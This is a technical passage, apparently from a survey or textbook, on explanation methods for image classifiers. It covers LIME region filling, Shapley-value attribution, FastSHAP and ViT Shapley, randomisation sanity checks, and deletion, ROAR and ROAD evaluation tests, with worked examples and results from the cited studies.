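Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared four superpixel algorithms on microscope images of blood cells infected with malaria. They measured how well LIME's top region matched the area a person had marked as the sign of infection, dividing the shared area by the combined area. The average for 85 correctly classified cells was 0.52 with quickshift at its default settings, 0.89 with quickshift tuned for the task, and 0.98 with compact watershed. They had tuned the settings to maximise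 this overlap, so high values were to be expected. Like the pointing game, this measure assesses plausibility rather than faithfulness. The study does show how far the highlighted area can move while the classifier stays the same.

### Grey patches and painted fillings

A photograph with half its regions greyed out looks unlike anything in ImageNet. Agarwal and Nguyen made 500 such copies of each of 200 photographs, and about a fifth of the 100,000 copies were labelled "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. Greying out only the background in a photograph of a freight car lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.83 to 0.003. A regression on such copies may count the background as evidence for the car when the grey patches themselves caused the drop in probability.

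The colour used to fill the hidden regions also affects the result. With only the top region of Sokol and Flach's husky photograph visible and the rest filled with mean colours, the classifier still gave "Eskimo dog" 77%. When the rest was black, "Eskimo dog" fell to 9% and "Siberian husky" came first with 59%.

Agarwal and Nguyen's remedy, LIME-G, fills the missing regions with a generative model trained to complete photographs. When they located objects by drawing boxes from the maps, the error rate was 28.05% with LIME and 26.55% with LIME-G. LIME-G also did better than LIME in a deletion test and about equally well in a third test, and its maps varied less between runs.

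Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, repeated the comparison with a newer generative model, LaMa, and got less favourable results for LIME-G. On a standard measure of how much a set of images differs from real photographs, where lower is better, LaMa's copies scored 6.7, LIME's mean-colour copies 30.5, and LIME-G's 56.5. In one photograph of a sticking plaster, LIME ranked the plaster first with LaMa's fillings but not with any of eight simple colour fillings.

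Plain LIME was the most stable, however. On a scale where 1 means that ten runs ranked the top regions identically, it scored 0.89, the LaMa version 0.85 and LIME-G 0.72. This contradicts Agarwal and Nguyen's result, possibly because they compared LIME-G with a version of LIME that used grey patches, while Lindl and colleagues compared it with one that used mean colours, which disturb a photograph less. The two studies also used different networks and numbers of copies. Speed was less of a problem than in 2016, when Ribeiro and colleagues reported ten minutes for LIME with Inception. Plain LIME took 4.4 seconds per photograph and the LaMa version about 12.

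A good generative model can also restore what LIME is meant to remove. Lindl and colleagues hid three rose hips, but a few pixels around the edges remained visible and LaMa painted the rose hips back. Extending the hidden area by several pixels solved this. A wider margin wouldn't help with snow, because a model filling one region of a snowy field will most likely paint more snow. The husky classifier's output would then hardly change, and LIME would give the snow little weight. Realistic filling therefore works better for compact objects than for backgrounds, where shortcuts are often found.

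### Properties that no region contains

Ribeiro and colleagues give an example of a problem that better regions or fillings can't fix: a model that labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro". Switching off any region leaves the sepia tone in all the others, so no region stands out. With mean-colour filling, even the switched-off regions stay sepia. The same problem arises with blur, overall contrast or the camera's colour balance.

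LIME's switches don't have to be regions, though. One switch could turn the sepia tone on and off for the whole photograph, and the regression would estimate its effect as usual. Because the user has to think of the switch first, this is mainly useful for testing shortcuts they already suspect.

### Can people predict the model?

The husky experiment asked students about trust and had independent readers judge their reasons. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reused the husky and wolf task but tested understanding more directly, by having people predict the model's answers on new photographs. The study covered three tasks and recruited 1,150 participants online.

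In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's answers and, in most groups, explanations. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs without explanations. Each person saw only one kind of explanation. One group saw no explanations, and a control group saw maps of visually striking areas, which had nothing to do with the model. Half the husky and wolf photographs were ones the model got wrong, so recognising a wolf was no advantage.

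The other two tasks used leaves from two plant families, which untrained people find hard to tell apart, and ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confused. The percentages of correct predictions in the last round were:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Control map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
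| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME, and the most similar method in the table is occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in the output. Since the control maps didn't help, the benefit came from information about the model, not just from having something extra to look at. This is better evidence than the original experiment that explanations can reveal a model's reliance on snow, though only for methods other than LIME.

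Plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the leaves, but no method did with the foxes. Maps that scored well in deletion tests were not generally more useful, so Colin and colleagues looked for another reason. They suggest that a map shows *where* the evidence is but not *what* it is. Highlighting the snow is enough to explain the husky classifier, but highlighting an ear doesn't show whether the network responds to its shape, size or fur. Consistent with this, maps helped less when the highlighted parts of the two categories looked more alike. That pattern comes from only three tasks, which also differed in their networks and in how much people already knew about the categories.

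## Changing an 8 into a 3: Shapley values for image regions

A handwritten 8 looks much like a 3 once someone erases the strokes that close its loops on the left. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* turned this into a test of attributions. If they show which pixels make a network prefer "8" to "3", blacking out those pixels should change its answer. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) used a small convolutional network that read 99.2% of test digits correctly. For each pixel, the researchers subtracted the attribution for "3" from the attribution for "8". They then erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 157 of them (20% of the image), and measured the change in the log-odds, which for a softmax network is the gap between the two class scores:

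log [P(8) / P(3)] = S(8) − S(3)

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) reused the network and the test to compare LIME, Shapley values and two versions of DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT passes a score back through the layers, as relevance propagation does, but measures each unit against its value for a baseline image. The newer version approximates Shapley values more closely. Lundberg and Lee report that erasures based on estimates closer to Shapley values changed the score more.

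The result is encouraging for Shapley values, but the comparison covered only 20 images, all of them easy. DeepLIFT explained the scores before softmax, while the other two methods explained the final output. LIME also ran far from its default settings, with 50,000 altered copies and single pixels instead of superpixels.

### Every order of arrival

The Shapley value divides a joint payoff according to what each player adds. Here the players are pixels, patches or superpixels, and the payoff v(S) is the class score when only the regions in the set S are visible and a baseline fills the rest. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) specifies that the class stays fixed, even if the network would give a masked image another label.

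Suppose we start from the baseline and reveal the regions one at a time in a random order. Each region changes the score by some amount when it appears. Its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible orders. With d regions, this is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of regions in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in S come before region i.

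For example, take a pooling step that outputs the larger of two responses, 5 from region A and 4 from region B. If A comes first, it adds 5 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, it adds 4 and A adds only 1. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 3 for A and 2 for B. Lundberg and Lee gave 52 people the same puzzle as a story in which three men get 5, 4 and 0 questions right, win $5 for the best score and have to share it. The participants' answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the other methods. This supports Shapley values as a fair way to share credit, but it doesn't show that people learn more about an image classifier from them.

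Cai lists four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together. The attributions add up to the difference between the score for the full image and the score for the baseline, which is the completeness property of integrated gradients. Two regions that always add the same amount to the score get equal credit, and a region that never adds anything gets none. If a score is the sum of two others, each region's attribution is the sum of its attributions for those two scores. This last axiom justifies the subtraction in the digit test, because attributing S(8) and S(3) separately and taking the difference gives the same result as attributing S(8) − S(3) directly.

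Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list of requirements, which includes consistency: if a model changes so that a region adds at least as much as before, whatever else is visible, the region's attribution must not fall. These requirements are reasonable for sharing credit, but they don't make the formula the right answer to every question about a classifier, and there are proven limits on what attributions that add up in this way can show.

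### Two tiny detectors

Occlusion, an older method, removes one region at a time. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered regions with a grey square to check whether a network was responding to the object or its surroundings. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) groups occlusion with LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. These methods differ partly in how they summarise the effects of removal. Two small detectors show how much the choice of summary matters.

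The first is the three-region detector from the LIME example, which outputs 1 only if all three regions are visible, so occlusion gives each region a score of 1. If we reveal the regions in random order, only the last one changes the output. Each region is last in a third of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/3. LIME with a wide bandwidth gives each region 1/4, by the earlier formula from Garreau and Mardaoui.

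The second detector outputs 1 if either of two regions is visible. Removing one region doesn't change the output because the other remains, so occlusion gives both 0. When the regions are added one at a time, the first one added changes the output from 0 to 1. Each region is first in half the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Wide-bandwidth LIME also gives each region 1/2 here, because with two relevant regions both methods give equal weight to the cases where the other region is present and absent.

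| Method | All three needed | Either of two enough | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 each | 0 each | What happens if only this region disappears? |
| Shapley value | 1/3 each | 1/2 each | What is this region's share of the total? |
| Wide-bandwidth LIME | 1/4 each | 1/2 each | How much does this region add, on average, when a coin toss decides whether each other region is visible? |

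Occlusion credits add up to 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so they can't be read as shares. A user who saw a blank occlusion map for the second detector might conclude that it ignored both regions. Shapley values lose information too, because they give each region 1/3 whether a detector needs all three regions or any one of them. Occlusion distinguishes these detectors, giving each region 1 if all three are needed and 0 if any one is enough, so a user who wants to know whether a cue is indispensable should remove it and check the detector's output.

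### A regression with particular weights

Lundberg and Lee's best-known result is that a regression like LIME's produces exact Shapley values if the weights are right. Their method, KernelSHAP, fits a linear surrogate model to altered copies of the image, with no penalty on large coefficients. If s of the d regions are visible in a copy, its weight is

π = (d − 1) / [C(d, s) · s · (d − s)]

where C(d, s) is the number of ways to choose s regions out of d. For four regions, copies with one or three visible get a weight of 1/4 and copies with two visible get 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full image, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly at both. LIME has no such constraint, which is why its surrogate got the three-region detector's output for the intact photograph wrong.

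The pooling example can be solved by hand. The two copies with one visible region have equal weights and outputs of 5 and 4. The coefficients a and b must add up to 5, and the regression minimises (5 − a)² + (4 − b)². With the sum fixed, the best fit makes both errors equal, which gives a = 3 and b = 2, the same values as before.

With 60 regions, Shapley weighting gives the 60 copies that show a single region about 15 times the total weight of all the copies that show exactly 30. LIME's coin tosses hardly ever produce a nearly empty or nearly complete image, so the two methods can give quite different coefficients for the same photograph, even with the same regions and filling.

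KernelSHAP also has the baseline problem. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values are defined using the model's expected output given the visible regions, but in practice programs fill the hidden regions with a fixed colour or with values from other images. The digit test used black, which is also the background colour, so every background pixel gets an attribution of zero, like the black car on a black baseline. This includes the empty space on the left of the 3, even though that space is an important difference between a 3 and an 8.

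### Too many subsets

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the score for every subset of the d regions, and there are 2ᵈ subsets. For 60 superpixels, that means about 10¹⁸ runs of the network, which would take about 36,000 years at a million runs per second.

The usual remedy is to sample subsets or orders. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025), for instance, used 5,000 samples for photographs divided into about 250 superpixels. That may be too few for accurate values. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, Covert, Kim and Lee (2022) found that KernelSHAP needed more than 100,000 samples to converge for a transformer with 196 patches. An estimate that hasn't converged no longer satisfies all the axioms that are the reason for using Shapley values.

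Researchers disagree about which kind of sampling is more efficient. Lundberg and Lee found that KernelSHAP needed fewer runs than a method that samples each feature's contributions separately. But in *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found that a method that samples whole orders needed fewer runs than KernelSHAP. On three tabular datasets, it took 300 to 1,000 runs to reach a given accuracy, while KernelSHAP took 1,200 to 2,000. Pairing each sampled subset with its complement reduced KernelSHAP's range to 250 to 1,000 runs.

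Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, tested KernelSHAP on 10,000 mosaics, each made of four ImageNet photographs, two from the target category and two from others. Positive attributions should fall on the first pair and negative ones on the second. They recommended KernelSHAP and relevance propagation over the other post-hoc methods, but only lukewarmly. For ResNet-50, even the best method averaged less than 0.6 for the share of attribution on the non-target photographs that was negative, and guessing would give 0.5. The test also assumes that the network finds its evidence in the matching photographs, and they acknowledge that attribution to a background shared by a whole category would score well.

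Expected gradients offer a cheaper approximation. To compute them, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* combines the average over baselines and the average along the path into one:

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ]

Each sample uses a random image x′ from the dataset and a random point α between 0 and 1 on the path from x′ to x. One backward pass then computes the gradient for every pixel. The published maps used 100 samples. The method is fast enough to use during training, where it adds one gradient computation per step. Training a network to have smooth maps more than doubled its accuracy on very noisy images, but lowered its accuracy on clean ones from 93% to 85%.

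Expected gradients still follow straight lines, whereas Shapley values switch regions fully on, one after another. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* gives an example where this matters, a network that outputs the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs are 2 and 3 and the baseline is zero, the first input stays smaller all along the straight path and gets the full credit of 2. Under the Shapley rule, whichever input is switched on last adds 2, so averaging over both orders gives each input 1. Expected gradients with only this baseline would also give the first input all the credit.

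### Networks trained to explain

Jethani and colleagues move most of the cost to a single round of training. Their explainer network, FastSHAP, takes an image and outputs an attribution for each cell of a 14 by 14 grid, for every category at once. It never sees a correct Shapley value. In each training step, the program picks an image, a category and a random subset S, drawn with KernelSHAP's weights, and adjusts the explainer to reduce

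[v(S) − v(nothing visible) − sum of φᵢ over the regions in S]²

FastSHAP spreads KernelSHAP's regression over the whole dataset. On a ten-category part of ImageNet, KernelSHAP took 1,089.5 minutes to explain 1,000 photographs. FastSHAP took 0.04 minutes, after 146 minutes of training, so it takes less total time than KernelSHAP after about 135 photographs. On a set of small colour photographs, that number rises to about 1,500 because training took longer and KernelSHAP was faster.

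FastSHAP is fast, but for photographs Jethani and colleagues didn't force its attributions to add up to the classifier's score, and they couldn't compare them with exact Shapley values. Instead, they removed the highest-ranked regions and measured the classifier's average remaining accuracy, where lower is better. FastSHAP scored 0.51, Grad-CAM 0.52 and KernelSHAP 0.68, though FastSHAP's lead over Grad-CAM is within the margin of error.

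Covert and colleagues built ViT Shapley, a similar explainer for vision transformers. A transformer can leave out a patch without filling it in, because self-attention can skip that patch's token. But ordinary transformers' predictions began to drift once more than about a quarter of the patches were missing, so they fine-tuned a copy of the classifier on images with missing patches. Their explainer's attributions do add up, and were about as accurate as KernelSHAP's after 120,000 runs.

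They tested the maps by deleting patches in order of importance and averaging the probability of the true label along the way. Lower is better:

| Method | Everyday photographs | Abnormal bone and joint radiographs |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.307 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.779 | 0.551 |
| Plain gradient | 0.808 | 0.537 |
| Attention rollout | 0.880 | 0.692 |
| Occlusion, one patch at a time | 0.917 | 0.694 |
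| Grad-CAM | 0.937 | 0.681 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.847 |

Occlusion's weak result would make sense if many patches carry overlapping evidence, as in the either-of-two detector. The test somewhat favours ViT Shapley, because the same fine-tuned classifier was used to train its explainer and to score the deletions. But ViT Shapley also came first when a separately trained classifier scored them. When Covert and colleagues retrained the classifier on the masked images, several methods beat ViT Shapley. They attribute this to the shape and position of the deleted area revealing the label.

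Fine-tuning raises a more serious problem for anyone looking for shortcuts, who needs to know which features the classifier uses directly. Both explainers describe a copy that learns to predict the original classifier's output from whatever is visible. The husky classifier's training photographs showed every wolf in snow, so a copy given only the fur can learn that the original would probably output "wolf". The fur then gets credit even though the original doesn't use it. Jethani and colleagues describe this as measuring the information a feature carries rather than the model's direct use of it.

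### Objects and feature maps as players

Another way to reduce the computation is to use fewer players. Explain Any Concept uses the Segment Anything Model, a program that outlines objects automatically, and estimates a Shapley value for each outlined segment. In *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, Hasić (2025) reports that this took 60 seconds per photograph and proposes a shortcut, Any Segment Explanation (ASE), that takes 1.6 seconds. ASE scores each segment by adding how much the output rises when only that segment is shown on the baseline to how much it falls when only that segment is removed.

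ASE uses only a segment's contributions when it arrives first and when it arrives last, and skips every position in between. For both tiny detectors, it gives each region a sensible total of 1. But if a detector needs any two of three regions, one region alone doesn't trigger it and removing one doesn't stop it, so ASE gives all three regions 0, while their Shapley values are 1/3 each. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ASE still beat Explain Any Concept in most insertion and deletion tests, partly because it ranks segments by the same two effects that the tests measure.

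Hasić's other method, CorrSHAP, keeps the Shapley calculation but tries only combinations of superpixels whose pixels are correlated. For ResNet-50 with quickshift regions, it cut the time from 25 seconds to about half a second and barely changed the test scores. However, a network may need two regions at once, such as an eye and an ear, and CorrSHAP could miss that if they look different.

Cai treats the positions in a network's late feature maps as the players. Removing a position means setting all its channels to zero, rather than hiding pixels. If the rest of the network behaves like a linear function, a position adds the same amount whatever order the positions are added in, and that amount is its Shapley value. The resulting map is the HiResCAM map before clipping. For a network that ends in averaging, the class score is linear in the last feature maps, so an unclipped class activation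 map already consists of exact Shapley values for this game. However, these values describe only the last step of the network, and a position's features may depend on pixels well outside the square of the image it covers.

Cai's ShapleyCAM adds a correction for curvature, which requires one more backward pass. With ResNet-50, it explained 50,000 photographs in 40 minutes, compared with 30 minutes for Grad-CAM. It scored 78.77 out of 100 on a combined quality measure, and Grad-CAM scored 78.64. The raw class score has no curvature at that layer, so the correction has an effect only because Cai adds the logarithm of the label's probability to the score being explained.

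## Random weights and deleted pixels: testing whether a heat map follows the model

Neural networks can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the skeleton. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) shows two heat maps for one such X-ray, both made with guided backpropagation. One is for a trained network, and the other is for the same network after the researchers replaced all its weights with random numbers, which erased its training. The two maps look almost identical.

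A map like this can't explain what the network learned, however sensible it looks. Comparing it with a doctor's markings might not expose the problem, since this only measures how plausible the map looks. Researchers have therefore developed tests that don't require anyone to know which pixels the network uses. Some tests change the network and check whether the map changes, while others change the pixels that the map ranks highest and check whether the network's output changes.

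### Replacing the trained weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and several small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised Inception v3's weights from the top down in 17 steps, starting with the layer that computes the class scores, and made new heat maps after each step. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

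The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed once the upper layers' weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed until the randomisation reached the layers closest to the image.

Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient in how it treats ReLU units on the way back through the network. An ordinary backward pass lets a gradient through if the unit was active for this image, and otherwise replaces it with zero. Guided backpropagation also replaces negative gradients with zero:

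R(below) = R(above) if the unit is active and R(above) > 0, otherwise 0

In an ordinary backward pass, positive and negative gradients partly cancel, and the upper weights determine which ones do. Guided backpropagation prevents much of this cancelling, which is probably why the upper weights have so little effect on its maps. This explanation also fits the earlier finding that the method gives nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog".

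A heat map can show edges even if the network is untrained. Suppose a tiny network slides a two-pixel filter with the arbitrary weights −1 and 2 along a row of pixels, applies ReLU and adds up the results. For a row with brightness 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, the filter gives 5, 5, −3, 1 and 1. The −3 falls on the step from bright to dark, and ReLU sets it to zero. The gradients for the four middle pixels are then 1, 2, −1 and 1, so the two pixels beside the step stand out even though the network has learned nothing.

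Adebayo and colleagues compared the heat maps with the output of edge detectors, which mark sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Some of the heat maps looked strikingly similar to that output. Someone who sees a bird's outline in a heat map may take it as confirmation that the network recognised the bird, even though an edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

Integrated gradients were a borderline case. With a black baseline, the method multiplies each pixel's value by an average gradient, and a photograph multiplied by random numbers still looks like the photograph. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a reply in which two of the method's inventors showed that integrated gradients fail the test when the comparison drops the signs of the attributions but pass when it keeps them.

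In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels instead of randomising the weights. A network can memorise thousands of randomly labelled digits, and theirs matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. If a method produces similar maps for this network and for one trained on the correct labels, its maps don't depend on the relationship between images and labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test on handwritten digits. Maps from integrated gradients still showed the digit when the method multiplied by the input, but looked random without that multiplication.

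### Objections to the randomisation test

A photograph of a single centred object may contain only one sensible thing to highlight. An untrained network responds more to a white digit than to its black background, so its map may mark the digit. A correct map of the trained network may mark it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the two maps can match without any fault in the method.

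To get around this, they designed tasks in which a trained network has to use only part of what is visible. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape, both with 99% accuracy. In another task, they put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. The categories were divided into two groups, and the correct label always came from the first. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy.

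Guided backpropagation did well on these tasks. In the published examples, its maps marked only the espresso for the network trained on the pairs. They marked both photographs for a network with random weights and for a pretrained network that hadn't been trained on the pairs. This shows that the method can respond to training when training changes which region matters. But if a trained and a random network give the same map for an ordinary image, such as an X-ray, you still can't tell from that map what training contributed. Yona and Greenfeld themselves conclude that the test may be too easy to separate good methods from bad ones.

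Binder and colleagues object to the way the test measures change. A common choice is the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2 · covariance + C) / (variance of A + variance of B + C)

where A and B are the patches and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6, this factor is about 0.6. For two patches of independent random noise the covariance is 0 on average, so the factor is close to 0, which counts as an excellent result. A program that ignored the network and drew new random dots each time would get a nearly perfect score. Plain gradient maps contain a lot of noise, so some of their success in the test may come from that.

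They also show that a faithful map shouldn't change completely when only the upper layers are random. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the layers above can't use it, and the patch should stay blank. Strong responses in the lower layers also tend to dominate in later layers. By their theorem, if one group of features is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, the chance that the weaker group contributes more after random weighting is at most about 3%. Skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of the lower layers' responses. When they randomised a single layer of a ResNet, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, and the relevance propagation maps barely changed.

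In a different kind of test, Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies. By this measure, guided backpropagation and relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients, almost the reverse of the randomisation results. Several of these researchers had developed relevance propagation and so had a stake in the result, but their argument about noise is mathematical and doesn't depend on that. The good result for guided backpropagation is harder to interpret, because if most networks recognise most photographs by the main object, a map that always outlines that object will do well without depending much on the network.

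Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, and a failure is still informative. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that heat maps computed from feature maps alone, without gradients, barely change when the last layer's weights are randomised. Such heat maps can't show why the network chose one label over another.

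Researchers now often combine weight randomisation with tests that alter the image. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) used both to check Grad-CAM maps of a hand-sign classifier before concluding that its predictions depend on the signing hand.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE, popularised two tests of this kind. Deletion starts with the full image and removes pixels or patches, from most to least important. After each step, the program records the probability of the label. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and adds the pixels back in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly.

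The area under the resulting curve summarises each test in one number. If the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as the program removes the image a quarter at a time, the area is 0.30. A worse ordering might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an area of 0.55. A lower area is better for deletion, and a higher area is better for insertion. A random ordering is a useful comparison, because the probability will eventually fall even if the map is worthless.

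*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharply focused maps do better in the deletion test, while spread-out maps do better in the insertion test because they add more secondary evidence early. It suggests that this is why RISE does especially well in insertion. It also rates deletion as the better test, because the first steps stay close to a real photograph, whereas the paper's insertion test starts from a black image.

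### A breast scan with black patches

Each deleted pixel needs a replacement, so deletion has the baseline problem too. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen measured how much the replacement matters. They used a vision transformer that sorts MRI scans of a single breast into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. The model processes each scan slice by slice, then combines the slices. Of 1,022 scans, they used 792 to train the model and 116 to test the maps. The model was right on only 57% of the test cases.

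They compared seven kinds of map: last-layer attention, attention rollout, Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and three methods that combine attention with gradients. For the deletion test, they removed patches in four ways. The first two replaced each patch with black or white, using values far outside the range of any test scan. The third was milder and used the lowest value in the patch's own scan. The fourth, attention masking, didn't replace the patch but blocked the other patches from using it inside the attention layers.

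These are some of the deletion scores, where lower is better:

| Order of removal | Black | Lowest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

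With black patches, Grad-CAM was only 0.008 better than a random order, and the margins of error overlapped. HiResCAM was slightly worse than random. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's advantage grew to 0.176, and HiResCAM was also clearly better than random. The model and the maps were the same both times, so someone who tested only with black patches might have dismissed maps that do identify important parts of the scan.

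If the model gave the same three probabilities for every scan, they would average 1/3 across the three classes, because they add up to one. A random order with black patches scored 0.355, not much above that. The black patches evidently disturbed the model so much that, wherever they fell, its output lost most of its connection to the scan. This left little room for a good ordering to do better than a random one.

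Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most reliable of the four because it separates the methods better and doesn't change the remaining intensities. Better separation doesn't prove accuracy, and attention masking has side effects too. For example, Covert, Kim and Lee found that ordinary transformers' predictions drift when many patches are missing. Attention masking is still easier to defend than inserting values that never occur in a scan.

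The ranking of the methods also depended on how much of the scan the test removed. Over the whole deletion curve, Grad-CAM tied with gradient attention rollout, which weights attention rollout by the gradient of the class score. Over the first 30% of the patches, gradient attention rollout did slightly better in deletion (0.110 against 0.117, where lower is better), while Grad-CAM did better in insertion (0.637 against 0.621). These gaps are small compared with the margins of error, so the study gives no firm reason to prefer either method.

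Attention rollout gives one map for all labels, so a test about one label isn't quite a fair comparison with Grad-CAM. Poolpol and colleagues therefore averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Grad-CAM's deletion score, where lower is better, then rose from 0.336 to 0.475, compared with 0.413 for attention rollout. They conclude that knowing the class accounts for part of Grad-CAM's advantage. But the averaged maps also used absolute gradients instead of dropping negative values, which may explain some of the loss.

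The model in this study is only 57% accurate. Poolpol and colleagues defend using it on the grounds that a faithful map should reflect what a model does, however accurate the model is. That follows from the definition of faithfulness, but a better model may use more localised evidence, and they accept that the ranking may not hold for such a model.

### Retraining on damaged images

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced an earlier solution, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They computed a map for every training and test image, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the mean colour, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images so that the replaced pixels would not be unfamiliar input. If the maps had found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate than the original.

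A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact ImageNet photographs to 0.5% when the researchers replaced a random 90% of the pixels. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the first network's drop therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images, not from missing information.

Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three photograph collections, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks each time. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random choice. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages noisy maps, was worse than a single map. Two variants did far better than random choice. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

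ROAR results need some care because the method tests a *different* network from the one that produced the maps. Suppose a network recognises horses by a copyright tag and the map correctly highlights the tag. Once the tag is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the horse itself, so accuracy may hardly fall and the faithful map would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem for redundant features, where accuracy may stay high until the last copy of the information is removed. A sharp drop is good evidence that the map highlighted something informative, but the lack of a drop is much weaker evidence about the original network.

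The shape of the removed area can also give the label away. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that reports whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map leads the program to blank out the object, which leaves a hole on the same side. The new network can read the answer from the hole, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. They express this as a sum:

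information about the label in the altered image = information in the remaining pixels + information in the shape of the hole − what the shape would add for someone who already has the altered image

A flat replacement colour leaves the hole visible in the altered image, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the information in the hole's shape. If the hole is invisible, the last two terms roughly cancel.

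Their method, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the hole by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. They found that once the hole is hidden, retraining makes little difference to the ranking of methods, so they skip it, which cuts computation by up to 99%. ROAD also brought the rankings from tests that remove the most important pixels first closer to those from tests that remove the least important first. But like the generative models used with LIME, this filling works better for small objects than for backgrounds.

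Removal tests can also favour blurry maps. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed finished maps with operations that used neither the network nor the data. By the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, this can't add information about how the network decides. Yet it often improved the ROAR score, mainly when it made the map blurrier, and they found a similar pattern with ROAD. Randomisation tests can instead favour noisy maps, so a method that does well in only one kind of test may do so simply because its maps are blurry or noisy.

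### Enough pixels and indispensable pixels

Even with a perfect replacement for deleted pixels, deletion and insertion would measure different things. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, separate two properties that a heat map does not distinguish. A set of pixels is *sufficient* if the network still gives the same label when everything else is masked, and *necessary* if masking only that set changes the label. In both cases they look for sets from which no pixel can be removed without losing the property.

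The detector from the previous section, which needs only one of two regions, illustrates the difference. Either region is sufficient and neither is necessary by itself, so the insertion curve jumps as soon as the first region appears, while the deletion curve stays flat until both are gone.

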